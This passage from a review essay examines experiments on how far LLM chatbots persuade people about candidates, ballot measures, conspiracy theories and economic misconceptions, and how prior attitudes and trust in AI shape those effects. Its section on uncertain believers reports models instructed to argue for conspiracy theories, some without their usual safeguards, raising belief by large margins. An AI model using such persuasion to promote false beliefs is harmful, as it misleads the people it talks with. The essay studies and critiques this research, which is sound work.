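In the Canadian data, the chatbots appeared to make some supporters more likely to vote. Among Carney supporters who started below 100%, likelihood of voting rose by 5.4 points after the conversation with the pro-Carney chatbot, while among those who started at 100% it fell by 1.2. For Poilievre supporters, the corresponding figures are a rise of 5.6 and a fall of 0.9. Lin and colleagues attributed a similar fall in Poland to regression to the mean. Regression to the mean also raises low first answers, so at least some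 of the rise would have happened without a chatbot.

### A ballot question with the sample split in advance

In the week before the 2024 election, the team ran a fourth experiment that avoids several of these problems. The 501 participants rated their support for Question 4 in Massachusetts, a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, from 0 to 100. The team divided them into three groups before random assignment, with a separate comparison for each group.

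| Group by first rating | Comparison | Participants | Effect on support (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents (below 20) | "Vote yes" chatbot against control chatbot | 99 | +14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Middle group (20 to 80) | "Vote yes" chatbot against "vote no" chatbot | 193 | +22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Strong supporters (above 80) | "Vote no" chatbot against control chatbot | 209 | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |

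The figures in the last column are not directly comparable, so they don't show that moderates are the easiest to persuade. The middle figure is the difference between two chatbots that argued in opposite directions, while the other two are the effect of one chatbot against a control. If the two chatbots moved the middle group equally far, each accounts for about 11 points, which is less than the effect on strong opponents. But the actual split is unknown, because no one in the middle group talked to the control chatbot, and one chatbot might have accounted for nearly all of the difference.

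The strong opponents and strong supporters are easier to compare, because both groups heard the case against their own view and both had a control. Opponents moved 9.3 points further than supporters. Based on the published standard errors, this difference has a standard error of about 4.7, so its statistical significance is borderline. Even if the difference is real, it may not be due to prior attitude. The arguments for legalisation, which opponents heard, may have been stronger or less familiar than the arguments against it, which supporters heard.

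The experiment also cannot show whether the same message moves opponents further than supporters, which is the comparison described in the first section. The team left out the group needed for this comparison, strong supporters who heard the "vote yes" chatbot, because such people have almost no room to move. Nai and Vargiu found this way of dealing with ceiling effects convincing. The design does give a clean estimate of how far a chatbot moves people with strong views when it argues against them. Both supporters and opponents moved toward the chatbot's position, and the opponents moved a good deal more than any group in the presidential experiment.

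The effects were also smaller on questions less closely related to the ballot measure. Strong opponents became 7.6 points more favourable to legalising drugs in general, but this change was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and their views on cannabis did not change significantly. People with firm opinions seem to have changed their views on the measure they discussed, but mostly not on related issues.

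Among strong opponents, the model with both first rating and chatbot explained under 10% of the variance in final support, compared with 94% in the presidential experiment. Everyone in this group had started between 0 and 20, so their first ratings varied too little to predict much. How strongly priors dominate therefore depends partly on who is in the sample. An experiment that recruits equal numbers of strong partisans from both sides will nearly always find that priors dominate.

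### Experiments that compare opponents with a control group

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in Britain had a proper control group and covered 707 political issues. The team used a machine-learning model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, based on the AI model used, its instructions and its training. Those conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Across all conversations, the corresponding effects were 9.4 and 15.2 points.

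In both ordinary conversations and the most persuasive ones, the effect on participants who initially disagreed was a little over 1.6 times the average. Better persuasion techniques therefore seem to have raised both effects by about the same proportion, widening the gap between them from 5.8 to 10.2 points. If, as an illustration, half the participants had disagreed at first, the other half would have moved by only 3.6 points in ordinary conversations and 5.7 in the most persuasive ones. Some of the difference between the two groups must be a ceiling effect.

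The same article argues that people differ fairly little in how they respond to political messages. Its evidence is that the AI model was only 0.43 points more persuasive when it knew a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their party, age and other details. The team reasons that such personalisation can work only if different people respond to different messages, so its small effect suggests that the differences between people are small.

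This is a good argument about differences in which messages persuade each group, but it doesn't apply to differences in how far each group moves regardless of the message. Suppose that opponents move by 15 points and supporters by 4, whatever the chatbot argues. Personalisation would then gain nothing, because no message would suit one group better than another, but prior attitude would still change the effect almost fourfold. The finding of 15.2 points among those who disagreed is therefore compatible with the finding on personalisation, and only the 15.2-point finding is about d.

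The voice experiment by Frantzi and colleagues estimates d directly. In this British study, 616 people rated whether feminism had "not gone far enough" (0) or "gone too far" (10). Some then talked with GPT-4o, which either took one of these two positions or had no assigned position. In the control group, first and second ratings correlated at 0.94. (That is a correlation, so the first rating accounts for 88% of the variance in the second, which is a little less than the 94% in the American election experiment.)

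Compared with the control group, the chatbot assigned the position that feminism had not gone far enough moved people 0.96 points towards that view. Its effect grew by a quarter of a point for each point that someone initially leaned the other way. Compared with a person who moved 0.96 points, someone three points more opposed would move about 1.7 points, and someone three points less opposed about 0.2. The chatbot without an assigned position also moved people towards "not far enough", by 0.37 points, and it too had a larger effect on those who disagreed with that view. The chatbot assigned the position that feminism had gone too far moved people 0.38 points towards that view, and its effect did not vary significantly with initial opinion.

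Strong opponents were, if anything, the most responsive people in this study. Movement could also look larger at the extremes if a ten-minute conversation made people's second answers less consistent with their first, but that should happen to a similar degree with all three chatbots. The link between first and final opinion instead differed a lot between them. Each point of first opinion went with 1.02 points of final opinion in the control group, 0.96 with the "too far" chatbot and 0.77 with the "not far enough" one. The results also stayed much the same when the team left out people with extreme opinions, so the ends of the scale probably don't explain all of the larger movement among strong opponents.

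Transcripts from the study suggest that some of the difference may have arisen because the "too far" chatbot often didn't answer people who disagreed with it, so they moved less than they could have. Frantzi and colleagues used another AI model to judge whether the chatbot had engaged with the reasons people gave for their views. The "not far enough" chatbot did so with 83% of those who disagreed with it. The "too far" chatbot did so with 92% of the people who agreed with it but only 24.5% of those who disagreed, and changed the subject far more often.

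An op-ed is the same for everyone, but a chatbot responds to what people say, so the treatment itself depends on the participant's prior attitude. This makes d harder to interpret as a fact about human psychology. If opponents move less after talking to a chatbot, they may have resisted good arguments or received worse ones. The election experiments have this problem by design, since the chatbots were given each person's preference and different instructions for the two sides.

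### When everyone is an opponent

In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in which GPT-4 always argued for a different position from the one the participant began with. One was on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and the other was on education, with 1,819. The education study asked about the place of teachers' own political and social views in the classroom.

The team chose the two topics partly because it expected them to show opposite partisan patterns. Earlier research had found that liberals hold their views on immigration with more moral conviction and less flexibility, while conservatives speak up more for restrictions on what schools teach. With only one topic, an apparent effect of party could easily have been due to the choice of topic.

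GPT-4 used one of four approaches: a single general message, a single message tailored to the participant, six turns of argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview". In a motivational interview, the interviewer helps people find their own reasons to change instead of pushing an argument. Argyle and colleagues included it because it should provoke less of the counterarguing that theories of motivated reasoning predict.

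All four approaches worked, with average effects of roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points. There was no clear evidence that the longer conversations or the tailored messages did better than the single general message, although the study was large enough to detect differences of 2 points. If counterarguing had held opponents back, one would expect the motivational interview to work better than the other approaches. Its lack of a clear advantage is only weak evidence against motivated reasoning, since GPT-4 may not be a very good motivational interviewer.

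The average effect among opponents was 2.5 to 4 points in Argyle and colleagues' study and 15.2 points in the British experiments, so being an opponent evidently doesn't determine how far a person will move. The two teams worked in different countries and used different AI models and outcome measures. Argyle and colleagues also picked two of the most divisive topics in American politics, while the British issues ranged much more widely. These differences may explain most of the gap.

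### Which of the two claims holds up

There is good support for the claim that prior attitudes predict final opinions about elections and topics like feminism far better than exposure to a chatbot does. The size of this gap is less meaningful than it looks, because it depends on how widely opinions in the sample vary. In the psychedelics experiment, where participants began with similar opinions, much of the gap disappeared.

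The evidence that prior attitudes change the size of the effect is weaker and comes from fewer studies. The three election experiments don't resolve this because their statistical interactions compare one end of the political scale with the other rather than a chatbot's opponents with its supporters. The British policy experiments and the voice experiment are more informative. In both, people who disagreed with the chatbot moved further than average, at least for some of the positions it took. The size of this difference is hard to estimate because supporters have less room to move and chatbots treat the two sides differently.

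None of these experiments found that a chatbot may sway the undecided but leaves committed opponents unmoved, which is the pattern people who dismiss AI persuasion usually have in mind. The clearest counterexample is the strong opponents of legal psychedelics, although there were only 99 of them and the true effect could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

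## Experiments on correcting false beliefs: effects by strength and importance of belief

Beliefs in conspiracy theories seem harder for a chatbot to change than views on candidates or ballot questions. Many psychologists think people hold these beliefs to satisfy needs, such as for certainty or for feeling unique. If so, facts should have little effect, and prior attitudes should be more likely to prevent persuasion here than on other topics.

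Most correction experiments include only people who hold the false belief, so their average effects measure persuasion among people who initially disagree with the correction. The open question is whether people who hold the belief firmly change their minds less than those who hold it weakly.

### The 2024 conspiracy experiments

This line of work began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which reported two main experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described in their own words a conspiracy theory they found credible and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, and participants rated their belief in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis excluded anyone whose rating was below 50.

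In the treatment group, GPT-4 Turbo received each person's explanation and rating and tried to talk them out of the theory. The control group chatted with it about a harmless topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Everyone then rated the same sentence again.

In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). After the first experiment, 27% of treated believers were below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect had not shrunk significantly at follow-ups ten days and two months later.

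Regression to the mean explains very little of the fall in belief. Belief in the control groups fell by about 1% and 3% of its starting level, compared with 21% and 19% in the treatment groups. Regression to the mean was probably small partly because people qualified mostly by describing a theory they believed, and the rating excluded only a few of them.

Results can look different when beliefs are selected by their initial ratings, as another outcome in the first experiment shows. Participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Among the theories a person had first rated above the midpoint, belief fell by 9.4 points after the debunking conversation and by 3.3 points after the neutral chat. Without a control group, about a third of the 9.4-point fall would have been mistaken for persuasion.

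### Strength of belief and importance of belief

Costello and colleagues tested whether the effect varied with how strongly people believed the theory and how important it was to their view of the world. The two can differ, since someone can be quite sure that Lee Harvey Oswald had help killing President Kennedy but hardly ever think about it.

The team found a U-shaped relation between the strength of a belief and how much it changed (p = 0.022). The article plots a fall in belief as a negative number, so belief presumably fell most among people who were fairly convinced, at the bottom of the U, and less among the barely convinced and the certain. Bayesian updating would produce the smaller effect among the certain, since people who are nearly certain should move less on the same evidence.

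The more a theory mattered to someone, the less the conversation reduced their belief in it (p = 0.025). Among people who gave the highest importance rating, the conversation still reduced belief by an estimated 5.8 points, but the interval ran from 0.3 to 11.4.

Adding strength to the statistical model raised R² by only 0.002, and adding importance raised it by 0.003. It would be easy to conclude that neither matters, but R² is a poor guide to how much an effect varies. Suppose final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, 60% of people have the debunking conversation, and it lowers belief by 14 points on average. The conversation itself then accounts for only 0.075 of R². If a moderator adds 0.003, the standard deviation of the effect across people is

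25 × √(0.003 / (0.6 × 0.4)) ≈ 2.8 points

The effect on most people would then be between about 11 and 17 points, but it could still be much lower for a small group. A tiny change in R² is therefore compatible with an effect of 5.8 points among the most invested believers.

The team also used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many traits for combinations that go with larger or smaller effects. The estimated reduction in belief ranged from 6.6 to 20.5 points across subgroups. Among people who called their theory extremely important, the median estimate was 9.7 points, compared with 5.8 in the direct comparison. This may be because such methods tend to pull estimates for small groups towards the overall average. The direct comparison is probably the safer estimate for the most invested believers.

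None of these estimates can rule out backfire in individuals. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) report, from their own reading of the transcripts from the 2024 experiments, that resistance was central to the responses of the participants most invested in a theory. Some thought the chatbot was naive, and others got angry. One complained of being "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses".

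Wardle and colleagues warn that the conversation may have strengthened such people's beliefs. That is possible, but an angry transcript is not evidence of it, because these people might have been just as convinced after talking about cats and dogs. The transcripts do make it more plausible that the effect really is smaller among invested believers.

### A data problem in the 2024 article

In June 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the published analysis did not apply the screening criteria as the manuscript described them, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers have sent *Science* a corrected analysis, and they report that its results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The journal was still evaluating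 this analysis when it published the notice.

Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the researchers reported the problem themselves. It also quotes Brendan Nyhan, whose work with Jason Reifler made the backfire effect famous, as saying he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

The accepted manuscript contains at least one inconsistency in the screening figures. Its results section gives the share of people who named a theory but rated it below the midpoint as 3.5% of 1,055 (about 37 people), while its methods section gives the number as 56. This may or may not be one of the problems the notice refers to.

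The averages of 16.8 and 12.3 points are so far from zero that a few dozen misclassified participants could hardly overturn them. The moderator results are more fragile, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04 and an interval for the most invested believers that only just excludes zero. Until *Science* finishes its evaluation, the exact figures for strength and importance are provisional.

### Did the strongest election deniers move most?

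A later study by some of the same researchers (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026, in *Dialogues on Democracy*) recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. In two experiments before the 2024 election, a chatbot fact-checked each person's claims, with arguments tailored either to the information they had given or to their values. Both versions reduced confidence in the claims more than an ordinary chat or a bare statement that the claim was wrong. The largest decreases were among the people with the strongest denial to begin with, which seems to reverse the usual expectation.

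That pattern could arise even if strong deniers are no more open to correction than weak ones. Suppose the average rating in the population is 50, the reliability of ratings is 0.9, and a correction lowers the rating each person would otherwise have given by a fifth.

| First rating | Second rating, control | Second rating, corrected | Fall from first rating | Effect against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
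| 60 | 59.0 | 47.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| 95 | 90.5 | 72.4 | 22.6 | 18.1 |

The strong denier's rating falls by 9.8 points more than the weak denier's. Regression to the mean accounts for 3.5 of those points, and comparing each denier with control participants who gave the same first answer would remove them. The other 6.3 points would remain in even the best experiment, because the correction reduces both deniers' belief by the same percentage and the strong denier has more belief to lose.

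Hopkins and colleagues had the control groups needed to remove the effect of regression to the mean. It matters whether the comparison by strength of denial used those groups, because the participants came from the survey supplier Lucid, whose respondents Costello and colleagues describe as relatively inattentive. Inattentive people give noisier first answers, which increases regression to the mean.

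The finding that the strongest deniers changed their views most is good evidence that strong deniers can be persuaded. It is much weaker evidence that they are easier to persuade than others, and the 2024 study suggests that people who were certain of their belief or heavily invested in it were harder to persuade.

### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Beliefs tied to prejudice might be especially resistant to correction. In January 2025, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* with 1,224 Americans who rated at least one of six antisemitic theories above the midpoint, about half of those surveyed. One group had a debunking conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a second talked with it about working from home. A third also talked with it about working from home, then read a message that called their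 belief a dangerous conspiracy theory but offered no counterarguments.

The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the neutral one, and by 9.3 points compared with the bare message. The bare message also made it obvious what the researchers hoped for, so it should have worked about as well as the debunking conversation if people were merely trying to please the researchers.

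The effect was smaller among people who scored highest on all six theories together, though the evidence for this is borderline (p = 0.052). It was also smaller among those who viewed Jews least favourably, with stronger evidence (p = 0.001). Regression to the mean and having more room to move on the scale don't readily explain these results, because both would tend to make the most extreme people move more.

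Attitudes towards Jews showed the opposite pattern. The conversation had no significant effect on average (+0.95 points on a 100-point scale), but among the 266 people who began below the midpoint, it raised favourability by 7.3 points compared with the control group (3.5 to 11.2). These people made up 22% of the sample, so a 7.3-point effect on them alone would raise the overall average by only 1.6 points.

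Regression to the mean doesn't explain the improvement among people who initially disliked Jews, because the control group was selected in the same way. They may have improved more than everyone else partly because people who already viewed Jews very favourably could not rise much further. But that limit can't explain why the conversation changed the attitudes of those who initially disliked Jews.

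In the same experiment, the most prejudiced participants changed their beliefs about the conspiracy less than others did, but changed their attitudes towards Jews more. Calling them "resistant" or "responsive" without saying which outcome is meant would be misleading.

About a month later, 896 participants returned. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it, and was now 70.3, so about 80% of the fall had lasted. Yet Rabb and colleagues estimate that only 49% of the original effect was still detectable, mainly because belief in the control group had also drifted down. Regression to the mean can be almost invisible when people answer twice within half an hour but matter a lot a month later. Among participants who were initially unfavourable towards Jews, the effect on attitudes towards Jews was no longer significant in a simple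 comparison with the control group.

### New beliefs and climate scepticism

Conversations with a language model reduced belief in new conspiracy theories, but by less than they reduced belief in older ones in other experiments. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested 789 Americans within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Some Democrats thought the attack was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. A five-turn conversation reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with an unrelated chat or a fact sheet. The corresponding effects were 0.64 for antisemitic theories and between 0.79 and 1.15 in the two 2024 experiments.

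The newest beliefs therefore changed least, which counts against the idea that a belief's history is the main obstacle to correcting it. This doesn't show that older beliefs are easier to correct, because few facts were available in the first days after the shooting, and some control participants had read a fact sheet that may have changed their minds too.

Czarnek and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of conversation to climate scepticism and inaction. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to check claims about the climate. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus found its answers more credible, but this correlation doesn't show whose beliefs the answers changed more. Sceptics could find ChatGPT less credible and still change their beliefs more, because they started further from the consensus.

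### A chatbot that only asks questions

The clearest claim that committed believers are immune to persuasion comes from a study without an untreated control group. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested street epistemology, a technique that avoids arguing and instead asks people why they believe something and how reliable their reasons are. The chatbot asked participants for their reasons and then for their doubts, and introduced no facts of its own.

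Participants first rated seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10. For each person, the researchers then picked one rated at least 6, preferably close to 8. Besides the chatbot group, one group wrote reasons for the belief, another wrote doubts about it, and a third wrote doubts about an everyday belief, for example that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Average belief fell in all four groups, by amounts that did not differ significantly.

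Meyer and colleagues conclude that reflection weakens both conspiracy beliefs and ordinary ones. But the study included only people who gave their belief a high first rating, and it had no control group that rated its belief again without reflecting. Regression to the mean would also lower the average rating in all four groups, so the study can't separate its effect from that of reflection.

The same problem affects the results for committed believers. The researchers found no significant change among the third of participants most inclined to believe in conspiracies, or among people who said being right about their view was extremely important to them. They suspect that the question about importance actually measured confidence, and they warn that average effects can hide resistance among the people policymakers most want to reach.

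The warning is reasonable, but regression to the mean could produce the result about conspiracy-minded people on its own, because people's later answers tend to drift towards the average of their own group. Suppose conspiracy-minded people rate a typical theory at 7 on average and others rate it at 3, with a reliability of 0.8 in both groups. Take someone from each group who first answered 8.

Conspiracy-minded: 7 + 0.8 × (8 − 7) = 7.8

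Others: 3 + 0.8 × (8 − 3) = 7.0

Without treatment, the first person's rating falls by 0.2 points and the second's by a full point. The first person, who is conspiracy-minded, seems resistant only because a rating of 8 was close to their usual answer.

By contrast, the 2024 experiments had a control group and found that general conspiracy-mindedness did not significantly change the effect. The most conspiracy-minded tenth of participants still moved by 9.1 points (2.7 to 15.4). The two chatbots also did different things, so both results could be right. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) later compared eight versions of the debunking conversation, and Rabb and colleagues take the lesson to be that the factual content produces most of the effect. A chatbot that only asks questions may therefore lack the content that moves committed believers.

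### People who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory

The experiments described above only tried to lower belief, but Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, also tried to raise it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. The AI argued for the theory in a randomly chosen half of the conversations and against it in the rest. The first experiment used a model without its usual safeguards, and the others used models with them. People who heard the case for a theory later had a second conversation that corrected the false claims.

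| Model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Model without its usual safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the rise and fall in belief did not differ significantly in size. Another model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to argue for the theories and argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to raise it.

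The figures in the table are changes between the first and second ratings, because these experiments included no neutral conversation for comparison. Costello and colleagues (2026) reasonably left it out because belief had hardly changed in earlier control groups, but those groups consisted of believers, and uncertain people's ratings might change differently on their own. If their ratings would have dropped by one point anyway, the model in the first row raised belief by 14.6 points and lowered it by 11.1, and the total gap between the two groups would still be 25.7 points. The finding that models can push belief in both directions is therefore secure, but it is a little less certain that the two effects are nearly equal.

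In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory lowered their belief in it by at least 40 points, but only 7% of those who heard arguments for it raised their belief by that much. The researchers suggest that true claims may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind, but the limits of the scale could also contribute to the difference. The average participant started at 55, and anyone who starts above 60 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40.

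Studying people who are uncertain about a theory lets researchers randomly assign them to a chatbot that argues for it or one that argues against it. If the chatbot instead argued against the theory with believers and for it with sceptics, any difference in persuasion could come from the direction of the argument or from other differences between the two groups. Starting near the middle also gives both versions of the chatbot roughly equal room to change people's beliefs.

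But such a sample contains almost no information about d, the change in the effect with prior attitude, because prior belief barely varies within it. The model in the first row lowered uncertain people's belief by 22% of its starting level, and the 2024 conversations lowered believers' belief by 21% and 19%. The similarity across these studies is suggestive, but they used different models and recruited different people, so it can't replace a comparison within one experiment.

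Uncertain people also differed a great deal in how easily they were swayed. The researchers estimated the gap between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it at 17.5 points for the quarter of people who were hardest to sway and 39.1 points for the quarter who were easiest. Since everyone started out uncertain, strength of belief can't be the main reason for this difference. Party and ideology weren't reliably associated with it either. Attitudes towards AI were the strongest predictors.

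The 13.6-point rise cannot be assumed to hold for people with firm views. A model that moves an undecided person from 55 to 69 might have no effect on someone who starts at 5, and the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues did not include such people. People who are already convinced start near the top of the scale, so a ceiling effect would hide most of any rise. Testing whether a chatbot entrenches committed believers would require an outcome that can still change in them, such as how long they hold the belief after a later correction.

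## Trust in AI and the chatbot's perceived political side

In the 2026 experiments on people who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory, attitudes towards AI predicted belief change better than party or ideology did. If trust in AI makes chatbots persuasive, warning people about chatbots should reduce their effect, and average effects should shrink if AI loses its reputation for neutrality. But people who trust AI differ from other people in many ways, any of which could make them easier to persuade. To find out whether trust is the cause, researchers have to change people's trust and see whether persuasion changes too.

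### Trust measured before the conversation

In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues put age, education, political views, religiosity, use of AI and several other traits into a single regression. Only greater trust in generative AI and greater trust in institutions were consistently associated with people changing their beliefs more.

People with minimal trust in AI still changed their minds. Using a causal forest, the team estimated an effect on them of 6.7 to 13.6 points, with a median of 9.8, about 70% of the average effect across the two experiments. The true share may be lower, because the same method probably overestimated the effect on the most invested believers. Like the article's other moderator results, these figures are provisional.

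In Canada, where trust in AI was the top-ranked trait, Lin and colleagues found that the gap between the two candidates' chatbots was wider among people who trusted AI more. In Poland, where age ranked first, the gap was narrower among older people. The ranking reflects how often the algorithm split the sample on a trait, weighted by how early it did so, not how much the effect changes with that trait. The team ran both analyses after seeing the data, so the difference between the two countries may mean very little.

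### Why trust may not be the cause

Age also ranked highest in the first 2024 conspiracy experiment, just ahead of trust in AI. This is a reason for caution about the role of trust, because a correlation between age and trust can make trust look important when it isn't.

Suppose that trust has no influence, but a chatbot moves people under 40 by 16 points and everyone else by 8. If 70% of the people who trust AI are under 40, but only 30% of those who distrust it are, the average effect is 13.6 points among people who trust AI and 10.4 among those who distrust it. A regression that includes age will remove this difference, but not differences due to unmeasured traits, such as a general readiness to go along with whoever is talking.

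The result on institutional trust could be a sign of such a trait. A simpler explanation is that the case against a conspiracy theory often relies on evidence from official inquiries and scientific bodies, and someone who distrusts those sources will discount the evidence whether a chatbot or a person presents it.

Distrustful people may also get weaker replies from the chatbot. For example, a person who only types that the chatbot is lying gives it no arguments to respond to.

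When researchers measure trust after the conversation, persuasion may have caused the trust. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had people debate with a chatbot and then rate how objective it had been. In three of the four experimental groups, people who gave higher ratings also changed their attitudes more. But people who have just changed their minds have a reason to call the chatbot fair, since the alternative is that a biased one persuaded them. The team also measured trust in the chatbot before the conversation, and this predicted attitude change much less consistently. In one group, people who thought the chatbot was more competent changed their attitudes more, while those who had more faith in its good intentions changed them less.

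### A warning that ChatGPT is against your party

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) changed what people thought of the chatbot with a warning about bias. The 2,144 American participants each held an economic misconception, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes is one less for a citizen. GPT-4.1 was instructed not to invent evidence and spent three rounds trying to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold.

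Just before the conversation, a random quarter of participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. The version for Republicans mentioned progressive websites and the mainstream media, and the version for Democrats mentioned cable news, X and conservative websites.

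Half of the people in this last group received only this warning (the "light" version). The other half received a "heavy" version, which added true facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a real photograph of him with a politician. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and they saw him with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and they saw him with Trump.

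| Warning | Average fall in agreement (0-to-4 scale) | Cut compared with no warning (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Light | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| Heavy | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

Both party warnings also reduced persuasion compared with the general statement about bias, so the effect depended on the claim that ChatGPT leaned towards the other side.

The heavy warning reduced complete changes of mind by a larger proportion. Among people who had strongly agreed with a misconception and got no warning, 34.4% stopped agreeing with it entirely or switched to the economists' statement. With the heavy warning, 22.1% did, a relative reduction of 36%.

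DiGiuseppe and Robison then tested whether the warning worked better on some people than on others. Its effect did not vary significantly with party, strength of partisanship, dislike of the other party, knowledge of the topic or prior trust in AI. It also did not differ significantly when the misconception was one that the person's own party tends to favour.

These null results are weak evidence that the warning works equally well on everyone. The standard error of the heavy warning's average effect is about 0.09 points. If the sample is split in half by trust in AI, the standard error of the difference between the halves is about twice that, so the difference would have to reach about 0.34 points, as large as the average effect, to be significant. If the warning cut belief change by 0.17 points among distrustful people and 0.51 among trusting people, the study would have had only about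 an even chance of detecting the difference.

The null result for trust in AI doesn't contradict the 2024 conspiracy experiments either. Costello and colleagues tested whether trust changes the effect of a conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison couldn't test that because everyone in their study had the persuasive conversation. Their null result is about whether trust changes the effect of a warning.

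People who got the heavy warning wrote more and, according to an AI model that compared pairs of transcripts, argued back more. They showed little sign of giving up or dismissing the chatbot, although the measure of dismissiveness was less reliable.

General trust in AI also fell, but only by 0.10 standard deviations. The same warning left agreement with the misconception 0.22 standard deviations higher than without a warning. People seem to have become warier of this particular conversation without changing their opinion of AI much.

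### Testing the 28%

The study had no untreated group for comparison, so all the changes in the table include some regression to the mean. The regression cancels out of the 0.34-point difference between no warning and the heavy warning, but it makes the percentage too small, because 0.34 is divided by a number that is too large.

| Regression to the mean in each group | Persuasion, no warning | Persuasion, heavy warning | True cut |
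|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 49% |

The size of the drift is unknown. Belief in well-known conspiracy theories fell by 3.3 points out of 100 after a neutral chat. If the drift were equally large here, it would be 0.13 points on the scale used here, and the true cut would be 32%.

It could easily be larger because of how DiGiuseppe and Robison measured agreement. People first chose between the misconception and the economists' statement, then rated how much they agreed with their choice. Anyone who picked the economists' statement the second time scored 0. A person who wavers between the two statements can therefore fall from 2 to 0 just by choosing the other one the second time.

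DiGiuseppe and Robison's other main conclusion, that most of the persuasion remained despite the heavy warning, is fairly safe. It would be wrong only if regression to the mean accounted for more than 0.52 points, or 43% of the total change among people who got no warning.

### A warning about persuasion in general

A warning that doesn't mention a party can also help protect people against AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In their first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

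The warning reduced attitude change by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and by 3.2 points in the second, where the result was borderline (p = 0.053). The reduction was almost the same, 3.5 points, for people in the second experiment who also learned which side the chatbot would argue for.

Orchinik and Rand's headline result is that warnings cut persuasion by 48%. But when they combined the results in points rather than percentages, warnings cut persuasion by 2.06 points, only 24% of the average 8.42-point shift among people who saw no warning.

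The gap probably comes from how the percentages were combined. Of the 32 comparisons, 30 came from the second experiment, which averaged about 27 people per group. In groups this small, people without a warning will sometimes move a long way by chance. The percentage cut then looks large and its standard error looks small, so the comparison gets extra weight. This would also help explain why the combined percentage is more than eight standard errors from zero, while the combined estimate in points is only three. A cut of between a quarter and a half is a safer summary than "one half".

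Regression to the mean works in the other direction. The chatbot argued against everyone's initial view, except for people near the middle of the scale, so some of the 8.42 points is drift toward the mean rather than persuasion. If 2 of those points were drift, a reduction of 2.06 points would cut the remaining 6.42 by 32%.

General trust in AI was only 0.8 points out of 100 lower among people who got a warning than among those who did not, and the difference was not significant.

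### Lower trust without a clear fall in persuasion

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) report almost the opposite pattern in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Their 1,223 American participants read an article instead of talking to a chatbot. Most read a misleading, ChatGPT-written article arguing for trickle-down economics, then answered questions that measured how much they relied on it. Before the article, some read a passage explaining that AI systems repeat human biases and make things up.

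This passage lowered trust in AI-generated information in both experiments but did not significantly reduce reliance on the article in either. ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes changed neither trust nor reliance. Correcting the article's content did reduce reliance.

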